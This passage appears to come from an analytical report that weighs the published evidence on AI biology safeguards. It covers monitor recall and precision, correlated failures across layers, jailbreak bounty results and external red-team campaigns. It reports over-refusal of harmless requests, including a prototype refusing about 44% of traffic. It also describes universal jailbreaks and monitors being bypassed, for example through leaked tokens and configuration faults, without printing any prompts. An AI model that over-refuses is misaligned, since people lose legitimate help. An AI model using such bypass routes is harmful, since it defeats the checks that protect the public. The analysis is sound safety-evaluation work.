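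The topical classifier was tested on prompts and answers distributed like production traffic, each labelled as biology or not biology. The labels were "synthetic", which most likely means that a model assigned them. That is a sensible way to label a lot of ordinary text, but if the labelling model and the classifier both classify a disguised biology question as not biology, the test counts the classifier as correct. The 0.960 is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier detects disguised requests.

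The classifier's recall is also largely a design choice, because OpenAI set the threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95. The resulting precision, 0.737, is more informative. It means that about one in four items sent to the reasoning monitor are not about biology, which wastes some compute but does not by itself block anyone.

The 0.960 is recall for all biology, most of which is harmless. Recall for dangerous biology could be higher if the missed 4% consists of passing remarks about diet or gardening, or much lower if it consists of requests written to look like something else.

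OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor missed about one in six of the items it should have flagged, and it should have allowed about 35% of the items it did flag.

### The earlier figure of 98.7%

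Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported a much better result for a reasoning monitor in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risks and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking on those conversations, and the monitor missed four, for a recall of 98.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 96.7% to 99.6%, and it would be wider if many of the conversations relied on the same few tricks.

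The 98.7% figure from April and the 83.8% figure from July come from different tests, so the drop does not show that the monitor got worse. In April, OpenAI simulated the blocking after the red-teaming, so red-teamers could not respond to a block by trying something else, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged. The July test set contained attacks that had already evaded an earlier monitor.

OpenAI did not publish how many of the harmful examples were old misses, so it is unclear how far they lower the recall figure. Suppose the July monitor caught 98.7% of the other harmful examples. A recall of 0.838 would then mean that it caught about 69% of the old misses if they made up half of the harmful examples, but only about 24% if they made up a fifth. The published figure therefore does not show how much the monitor improved on past misses.

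### The same figures for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent, it reprinted the July figures without repeating the tests behind them. It explained that the same models powered the protections for both products.

This argument is fair but limited. The topical classifier and the reasoning monitor are separate from the model they guard and read its text, so rerunning them on the same stored prompts and answers would have given the same results, apart from random variation.

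GPT-5 introduced "safe-completions", a training method that judges whether the answer is safe instead of whether the user's intent seems bad. A model trained this way often gives a partial, general answer where an older one would have refused. More of its answers therefore probably fall close to the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use, where the monitor is least accurate.

GPT-5 was also available through the API, where other companies' software writes many of the prompts. A classifier threshold that gives 0.960 recall on one mix of traffic may give higher or lower recall on another. The API also changed the timing of the checks. OpenAI may withhold output from flagged users until the monitor clears it, but in other cases the monitor may run while the model is still writing and interrupt it partway, so some harmful text could get out first. Red-teamers attacked GPT-5, some of them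 with an early version of the monitor running. In one campaign, OpenAI reviewed 60 of the reported jailbreaks and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 (96.7%). It attributed the other two to grading errors. This is a new catch rate, but it comes from a small sample and has no accompanying precision figure.

OpenAI has relied on the same argument for later releases, that a monitor works the same way whichever model wrote the text. It gave the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 the same set of safeguards as the July versions. But by then the safeguards included classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The argument does not apply to these classifiers, because they have to be trained separately for each model.

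### Multiplying the layers

A harmful answer reaches the user only if refusal training fails and the monitor then misses it. The monitor catches it if both stages work, which on the July figures happens 0.960 × 0.838 = 80.4% of the time. Refusal training failed on 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts. Multiplying gives

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4% of hard prompts getting past every layer. With GPT-5's refusal score the answer is about 1.5%.

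The three numbers come from different test sets: 0.121 from red-teamers' prompts, 0.960 from ordinary traffic, and 0.838 from a collection of borderline cases and old misses. They are not known to all hold for any single set of prompts. The 2.4% figure is too pessimistic in some respects, because the reasoning monitor's test was harder than most attacks would be, and because the system checks both the question and the answer, which gives it more than one chance to catch a problem.

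Multiplying also assumes that the layers fail independently. What the calculation needs is the monitor's miss rate on the particular prompts that have already beaten refusal training, and this could be far higher than its average miss rate. Write a for the share of prompts on which refusal training fails, b for the share the monitor would miss, and ρ for the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The share that gets through is

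a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

With a = 0.121 and b = 0.196, the combined miss rate is 2.4% if the correlation is zero and 7.5% if it is 0.4. It would be 12.1% if the monitor missed every answer that got past refusal training, which is possible even with an 80% catch rate.

There are reasons to expect some positive correlation between the model's failures and the monitor's. A disguise that hides a question's purpose from one language model may well hide it from another. OpenAI also used the same taxonomy to train the model and build the monitor, so if the taxonomy misclassifies a dangerous topic, both layers will tend to let it through. However, the monitor can read the finished answer, which should weaken the correlation. A convoluted prompt may lead the model to write something plainly about weapons, which the monitor can easily catch. Outside testers of GPT-5 found several jailbreaks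 of this kind, and one that beat every layer. The monitor would have blocked 58 GPT-5 jailbreaks that got past the model, which is evidence against a strong correlation on attacks like those.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provides further evidence on whether misses are correlated. It reports separate recall figures for prompts and for the model's answers ("generations"), plus an overall figure. OpenAI does not define the overall figure, but presumably the system succeeds if it flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, we can compare overall recall with what it would be if the misses were independent.

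| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall if misses were independent | Overall as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

In biology, the system missed 5.2% of cases, about four times as many as expected if errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point. The same monitor does both checks, so their errors should overlap more than those of the monitor and refusal training. Still, multiplying the miss rates would have greatly underestimated how often this real system missed cases.

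OpenAI evidently takes the problem seriously, because by GPT-5.6 it was training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". It could show how well this worked by publishing the monitor's recall on prompts that got past GPT-5.6's refusals, as it did on a small scale for GPT-5.

Even a correct average would be a poor measure of the risk from a universal jailbreak. If 2.4% of prompts got through at random, an attacker would need about 1,250 attempts to get 30 answers, while someone with a method that reliably beats all three layers would need only 30 attempts.

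### Precision when misuse is rare

Because precision falls as harmful messages become rarer, the reasoning monitor's 0.647 should not be expected on live traffic. For recall r, false-positive rate f, and a share s of conversations that really do belong in a blocked class,

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s)).

OpenAI didn't publish the false-positive rate for the hard test set or the share of its examples that belonged in a blocked class. The false-positive rate would be about 46% if half of the examples belonged in a blocked class, and about 15% if a quarter did. It should be far lower on live traffic, because most real biology questions are much easier to judge than these examples. But the share of conversations that belong in a blocked class is presumably far lower too.

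The table keeps recall at 0.838 and uses assumed values for the rest.

| Setting | Share in a blocked class | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test set | 1 in 2 | 46% | 65% |
| Biology traffic | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 7.7% |
| Biology traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Biology traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 7.7% |

In the third row, about one flag in 120 is correct. If one conversation in 10,000 belonged in a blocked class, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 22,000 harmless conversations to keep a precision of 0.647.

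Whether low precision matters depends on what OpenAI does with a flag. A 1% false-positive rate may be acceptable for blocking answers, since 99% of harmless biology conversations still go ahead normally. Banning 120 people to catch one would not be acceptable, which is a good reason to have human experts review accounts.

The monitor can correctly flag a question from someone with no bad intentions. High-risk dual use includes work on vaccines and drugs, so blocking a vaccine researcher's detailed question counts as a success in the statistics. The share of blocks that stop someone with bad intentions must therefore be lower than the precision figure, probably by a wide margin.

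### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI has not reported these figures consistently. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives no recall or precision figure for the biology monitor. OpenAI says that expert red-teamers could still get the model itself to fail, but that the final safeguards blocked all the high-severity biological jailbreaks that the red-teaming campaigns had identified and verified. This amounts to 100% on a set of unknown size, made up of attacks that OpenAI knew about before launch. It is a useful check that the safeguards block known jailbreaks, but a much weaker claim than a recall figure on new attacks.

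OpenAI reported recall again with GPT-5.6 in July, at 94.8% for biology. The test examples were again hard ones, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted to be sure of catching, and synthetic examples of behaviour too rare to find in practice. The 94.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.4% (the product of the July 2025 recalls), because the test set and the thing measured both changed. OpenAI said that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, but the GPT-5.5 card has no figure for it.

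OpenAI did not report precision alongside the 94.8% figure, so it is unknown how much legitimate biology content the monitor wrongly blocks. OpenAI also reported an early recall of 93.5% on prompts from red-teamers attempting six new tasks. These tasks stand in for threats at its Critical level, above High, where a model could help an expert create a novel threat.

Refusal-training scores have become more informative because OpenAI now reports how often the model answers harmless advanced biology questions. The scores below come from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They were measured on different test sets from the 2025 scores.

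| Model | Safe on severe requests | Safe on dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.4 did clearly better than GPT-5.2 on the two safety columns, but it also refused about 30% of harmless requests, twice as many as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on safety but refused far fewer harmless requests. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on safety and only slightly worse on harmless requests, so here the training itself seems to have improved.

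The Astra card also shows that a refusal score can depend heavily on the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in the table above, but it refused only 10.3% when OpenAI used jailbreaks written by automated attackers. A low score was expected because OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat its earlier models. Astra refused 98.2%, and half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in its training. The failure rate of GPT-5.6's refusal training in the multiplication could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 90%, depending on the prompts.

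An outside test produced less favourable results than OpenAI's recall figure. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models on the same test refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio chose which prompts a model should refuse, whereas OpenAI measured recall against its own taxonomy, so a monitor could apply OpenAI's policy almost perfectly and still score poorly on SecureBio's test. SecureBio also noted that the answers it counted as non-refusals varied considerably in risk. With Astra, the refusal rate for high-risk prompts rose to 82.9%, and the answer rate for harmless ones fell to 95.3%.

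## Bug bounties and public jailbreak challenges

Block rates and recall are measured on stored prompts, but human attackers can change tactics after a block. In a jailbreak bounty, a developer pays outsiders to keep trying until they get past the safeguards.

Results from bug bounties and public jailbreak challenges are usually published as a short claim, such as that nobody found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. Even with the same safeguards, the result can change depending on who took part, how many questions a jailbreak had to answer, how much detail counted as an answer, what feedback the attackers got, how much a success paid and how the developer counted hours.

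### Anthropic's first programme

Anthropic ran its first programme through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of about 800 applicants, selecting for available time, experience and ethical judgment. They counted 183 as active, meaning those who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received a description of how the safeguards worked.

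Participants had to use one jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its rubric score was at least half that of an average answer produced without safeguards. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

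Participants' hours were not recorded directly, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They counted the fixed blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of that interval. The researchers warn that relying on self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high.

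None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because partial successes also earned money. Almost $3,000 of that went to people who filled in the survey. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap.

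Anthropic would reply that a novice needs help with most of the steps in a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed detailed answers at all of N steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The model probably understates the danger of partial jailbreaks, because a real attacker who fails at one step can try again or look for the missing answer elsewhere.

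Attackers can also share their methods. Four reports reached the half mark on even the hardest of the ten questions, so someone with all the reports would have had a passing answer to every question. The researchers believe many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Even so, the finding is only that no participant had one method that answered every question, and the participants as a group had answered them all at least partially.

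One submission at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to a mistake in how they had deployed the system, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which component had failed. Anthropic later changed its position and, in its ASL-3 report, recognised jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the first programme's count would be one instead of zero.

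The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so even a true count of zero would have been weak evidence about a product people could use.

### The February 2025 challenge

Anthropic opened its next test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another, and an automated grader checked the model's answers. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

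The safeguards held for five days, and then four participants (one of them a team of two) cleared all eight levels on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that only the team had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, because the method needed significant changes for some questions and had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

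This explains why Anthropic's totals differ. The ASL-3 report counts the four who answered all eight questions. When Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, it evidently counted only the team's jailbreak.

The 339 participants often cited alongside the four successes are the people who passed the first question. Four out of 339 is about 1.2%, but the share of all attackers who succeeded must be lower, because the total excludes anyone who tried the first question and failed.

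The winners each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Even with a method that worked on most questions, the rest were still hard. Participants who had already passed seven questions needed at least three more hours of active effort for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A novice with a copied jailbreak would probably face some of the same work, without a grader's feedback.

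### No successes, then four

Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours does not mean that none exists. Suppose successes arrive at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in H hours is e^(−rH). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

r = ln(20) / H ≈ 3 / H.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 4,720 hours, the 95% upper bound is about one success per 1,570 hours. The bound rises to one per 1,080 hours if the true number of hours was at the low end of the published interval, and to about one per 1,000 if the deployment fault counts as a success.

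Participants in the February challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 925 hours per success. This is the rate to compare with the bound, because the bound's 4,720 hours include everyone who failed. The mean of 50 hours per success covers only the roughly 200 hours spent by people who succeeded, which explains most of its large apparent conflict with the bound.

That is still above the bound, but the first programme required a single jailbreak that worked on all the questions, and only one or two of the February winners had one. If the underlying rate had been the same in both programmes, the chance of all four successes falling in February would be (3,700 / 8,420)^4, or about 4%. If only the team's universal jailbreak is counted, the chance is 44%, so the two results are consistent with equally strong safeguards.

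The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Finding a universal jailbreak seems to take sustained work by one person, so a hundred people working an hour each are not equivalent to one person working a hundred hours. The average active participant in the first programme spent about 26 hours, less than the fastest winner needed in February. The number of people who worked more than 33 hours, or more than 50, would be more informative than the total hours.

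The programmes also differed in ways that could have changed the true rate.

| | First programme | February 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 405 invited, about 183 active | Open to the public |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Pass mark, relative to an average unguarded answer | 50% | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
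| Feedback | One retry for most of the programme | Repeated automated grading |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Answered every question | None | Four, one with a universal jailbreak |

Feedback is probably the most important difference between the two programmes. In February, participants could change an attack, see whether the answer passed, and repeat dozens of times on one question. In the first programme, they had to submit a report and got one more try. Anthropic pointed out that real attackers have no grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much slower and harder.

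The safeguards had changed too. The February classifiers covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic had apparently tuned them to refuse far less than the prototype did, which would make attacks easier. The questions may also have been easier. Difficulty varied so much among the first programme's questions that swapping a few could determine whether anyone clears the whole set.

The pass mark, by contrast, was stricter in the February challenge than in the programme that nobody beat. Seven of the eight February questions required more than half the detail of an average unguarded answer. Anthropic did not vary these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

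### Paying for jailbreaks in the deployed system

Neither programme tested the biology classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set up a continuing bounty for those classifiers, which pays $1,500 to $26,000 per universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions the jailbreak works on and how much detail it preserves. It noted that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs about 50 hours, as in February.

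This hourly rate applies only to people who succeed. Across all 3,700 hours, the February challenge paid $55,000, or about $15 an hour, and the first programme paid about $20 an hour. Even if each of the four February winners had received $26,000, the average would have been $28. Someone confident of success might find the bounty attractive, but most skilled people could earn more elsewhere, so a long period without a valid report could mean that few of them are looking.

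The bounty also has to compete with what other buyers would pay. Anthropic said it would track the number of active participants and watch for black-market sales, and might raise the bounty if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more. These checks make sense because a lack of reports is reassuring only if capable people are searching and would report what they find.

At launch, Anthropic said that it had found "several" methods of extracting relevant information through this bounty and its other red-teaming, and that it had effective fixes for them. It did not publish how many came from the bounty, how many were universal, how long they took or how much it paid.

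### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic published much fuller counts in 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems. They used eight questions on CBRN weapons and kept the half mark, but changed what they counted. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions, so it can fall short of a universal jailbreak. They divided the number of these by the number of queries that red-teamers sent. (They left out users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since some people may have joined for the free access.)

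The 95% intervals in the table follow from the counts alone, treating each vulnerability as an independent random event.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |

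The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. The true rate could plausibly range from one in about 7.8 million queries to one in about 36,000, and the higher of these rates is well above the best estimate for the previous generation. If the two systems were equally robust, their 14 vulnerabilities would still split at least this favourably for the new one about 15% of the time. There are sound reasons to expect the new design to be better, and it may well be, but the bounty counts are weak evidence that it is.

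Counting by hours gives a similar result. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none reached the half mark on all eight questions. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. The rate in the February 2025 challenge, where four people cleared every level, was lower than that.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. This comparison favours the system with the fewest vulnerabilities found, because the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time even when the difficulty is the same. They acknowledge that such measures depend strongly on how much red-teaming each system received, so they prefer the rate per query.

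Queries are also a flawed unit of effort. The 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours average about 114 an hour, compared with about 80 in the February challenge. If attackers use scripts to send many slight variations, the number of queries rises much faster than the real effort, and the vulnerability rate falls even though the safeguards haven't improved.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum payment to $35,000, and gave participants practice questions with their grading rubrics. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and especially detailed answers, and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material should have made attacks easier to develop, but the lower payments for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that would have counted as high-risk.

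The same paper reports more than one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's earlier design. Four jailbreaks answered all the questions at the half mark, after an average of 27 self-reported hours, in a separate test that used a different model and a broader set of questions than the February challenge. One jailbreak did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

No jailbreak from the bounty got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Their success is the clearest evidence that a bounty can miss weaknesses that more capable attackers find.

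### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI opened a biology bounty on the day it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using multiple prompts. OpenAI chose participants from a vetted list and applicants, and testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the launch. The results could therefore help OpenAI fix faults, but could not inform its decision to release the agent. The system card likewise describes the bounty's purpose as checking whether a universal jailbreak exists after deployment.

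OpenAI's task is stricter than Anthropic's in that it asked for a single prompt that works on every question from a clean chat. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy, which leaves some room to adapt the wording. An attacker who rewrites the prompt a little for each question could be just as dangerous and still not win OpenAI's top prize.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and added a condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation. Testing began on 16 September, almost six weeks after GPT-5's release. The new condition fits OpenAI's reliance on account bans, since an attacker who sets off the monitor may not get to finish a long project. It also means that someone who obtained all ten answers but was flagged once would not qualify.

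OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the set to five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It kept the $25,000 prize for a universal jailbreak but listed no separate prize for answering the questions with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize to $50,000. The increase may mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that the old prize had attracted too few people.

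OpenAI does not say in its announcements how many people took part in any of these rounds, how long they worked, how many questions anyone answered or whether anyone won. Participants can't disclose this information either, because they had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In the 2025 rounds and the original GPT-5.5 round, these agreements covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is sensible to keep working attacks secret, but a company can publish hours and counts without revealing them, as Anthropic has done in its reports.

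OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. This figure cannot be converted into hours of skilled human work. Automated searches can try far more variations than a person can, but how much that adds depends on whether they can produce the kinds of attack that people invent.

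## What external red teams found

In addition to bug bounties, which depend on who decides to take part, OpenAI and Anthropic chose outside testers to attack the safeguards for their 2025 launches. The testers included contracted biologists, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the security company Gray Swan, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

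Testers got past at least some of the safeguards in nearly every campaign, and AISI got past all of them more than once. The developers then fixed much of what the testers found, so the results are good evidence of the weaknesses that existed before launch but much weaker evidence of how hard it was to find new ones after launch.

The system cards that OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 give the most detail.

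| Campaign | Access | Effort | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: 16 biosafety PhDs | Pre-release product | Hours not published | 16 of 179 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold | Fixed, or judged to be allowed content |
| Agent: FAR.AI | Not specified | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities | Not specified |
| Agent: AISI | Prototypes and inside information | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven |
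| GPT-5: 19 biology PhDs | API | About 380 hours | 46 reports, three practically useful | Monitor would have blocked the three |
| GPT-5: FAR.AI | API | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities | Some fixes planned for after launch |
| GPT-5: Gray Swan | Gray Swan's online arena | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes (0.98%) | Monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 sampled |
| GPT-5: AISI | Prototypes and inside information | Hours not published | One jailbreak through every layer | Patch under way at publication |

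### ChatGPT agent

The 16 contracted testers had all attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards before. They tested with refusal training in place and early versions of the monitor running. Each chose a rubric representing part of a weapons pathway and tried to score as high as possible on it. They made a submission whenever they thought one or more conversations, taken together, were unsafe.

Testers considered 110 of the 179 submissions unsafe. The other 69 were conversations they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had refused something harmless. Those 25 could hardly have exceeded a risk threshold, so including them in the 9% rate (16 of 179) makes the safeguards look slightly better than they were. If all 16 submissions that exceeded a threshold were among the 110 considered unsafe, the rate for that group was about 15%.

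OpenAI dealt with each of the 16 before release by changing its moderation or the product, or by deciding after a manual review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many it allowed. That number would be useful because an allowed answer that exceeds a biological-risk threshold suggests that either the rubric gives credit for harmless detail or the policy is too loose.

The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found each got past some layers of defence but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resilient to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. But it warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. If so, the number of layers overstates the protection, because an attacker who defeats the monitor has overcome most of the defences.

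AISI found the most serious problems. It first tested o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, using biology questions that OpenAI supplied. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched them all and said it would give AISI the updated system for further testing, so the card includes no outside check on the final version.

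CAISI also had early access, but the card gives no results from its safeguard tests. CAISI's best-known finding about ChatGPT agent, a way to take control of a user's session, concerned cybersecurity, not biology.

### GPT-5

OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, covering biology, violent attack planning and other topics. A month later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described "5000+ hours" of testing as part of the work on biological safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 system card. The card gives hours for only two of the biology campaigns, totaling 460. The biology total must be higher, because the other campaigns also took time, but nothing in the card suggests that it was close to 5,000.

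OpenAI ran three biology campaigns with its own contractors. In the first, people who held or were working towards a PhD tried to create harmful conversations and compared the answers of gpt-5-thinking and o3. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 53.2% to 66.9%. About 200 independent comparisons would produce an interval that wide.

OpenAI also gives an effect size, Cohen's h, of 0.40. For two proportions p and q, this is

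h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√q).

OpenAI's figure compares 60% with 40%, but these percentages come from the same result and add up to 100%, so one determines the other. Measured against the 50% expected from two equally safe models, the effect size (Cohen's h) is 0.20, which statisticians conventionally call small. Whatever the effect size, a model can be judged safer than another and still give dangerous answers.

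In the second campaign, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the fullest possible answers on ten weapons-related rubrics. The two models scored similarly, though o3 often revealed slightly more. Both campaigns suggest a modest improvement in the model's own behaviour.

In the third campaign, 19 biology PhDs had ten days with the API. About half had attacked OpenAI's models this way before, and OpenAI chose the rest for their knowledge of computational biology. They averaged one report for every 8.2 hours of work. Most reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI thought only three included specific, actionable information of practical use, or one for every 127 hours of work. The testers shared discoveries in a group chat, so several reports may have come from the same idea.

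OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked the content in all three. This presumably refers to a later version of the monitor, since a prototype was already running during the campaign. The testers had no chance to look for a way around the later version's blocks.

Gray Swan's participants made far more attempts, and the system blocked them once every four messages on average. OpenAI sorted the 277 successful reports into six groups of similar jailbreaks and checked ten from each group against the monitor. Excluding two cases that OpenAI attributed to grading errors, the monitor would have blocked all 58. By the rule of three, its miss rate on such attacks could be as high as about 5%. If the monitor responds the same way to every jailbreak in a group, the sample amounts to six blocked attacks out of six, and the upper bound rises to 39%.

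Taking ten from each group also gives rare and common jailbreaks equal weight. This is a sensible way to check that the monitor recognises each type, but the 96.7% does not estimate the share of the 277 that the monitor would have blocked.

In its second test, FAR.AI found one possible way past the monitoring, but it made the answers much worse. FAR.AI found no jailbreak that got past every layer and still produced good answers, but it did find a general-purpose technique that got past some layers and could extract some information. OpenAI expected use of that technique to trigger enforcement.

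OpenAI said it was working on some of FAR.AI's findings and would strengthen the system after launch. For anything it had not fixed, it referred readers to the card's discussion of residual risk. That discussion covers broad concerns, such as unclear policy boundaries and users who piece together harmless-looking answers, but it does not identify any specific vulnerability from the tests, so readers can't tell which of FAR.AI's findings remained open.

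AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the output from all but one of them. That one got through every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card came out on launch day.

The collaboration with AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports between May and August. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers and to others by changing the product or how it enforced its policies. A few reports concerned configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Measuring recall on stored prompts cannot reveal these errors, because every prompt in the test goes directly to the monitor.

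### Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers

AISI and CAISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, including more than one universal jailbreak.

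One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that Anthropic decided a simple patch could not fix, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The government testers found another using an automated system they had built, which started with a weaker jailbreak and improved it step by step. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences in September 2025.

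Anthropic did not publish how many vulnerabilities there were, how many hours they took to find, or which ones affected the classifiers that launched with Opus 4. In its launch report, Anthropic said the jailbreaks it knew of mostly produced badly degraded answers, "but this has varied." It later acknowledged the existence of universal jailbreaks more openly, but was no more precise about their number.

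The testers have said less than the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies gave AISI in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Most public information about specific government results therefore comes from the developers whose products were tested.

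### Why the counts cannot be pooled

Adding these campaigns together would not give a meaningful overall success rate, because attempts, reports, hours and universal attacks are different measures.

Gray Swan's 0.98% is the share of attempts that worked. That share falls if participants try many ideas that have little chance of working, and rises if someone keeps reusing a method that works. The six groups of jailbreaks are a better guide to the number of distinct weaknesses than the 277 successes.

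The number of reports depends on what testers submit and what the developer counts. The campaign with 19 biologists produced either 46 jailbreaks or three, depending on how useful an answer has to be to count. OpenAI used a different standard for the agent, a rubric score above an unpublished threshold.

Hours of work come closer to measuring difficulty, but an hour from a biologist who is new to jailbreaking is not equivalent to an hour from an AISI specialist who can read the monitor's reasoning.

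The number of universal attacks is the measure that best fits the threat model, but AISI's seven attacks come without a measure of the effort they took. The four rounds could have involved a few days of searching or several months.

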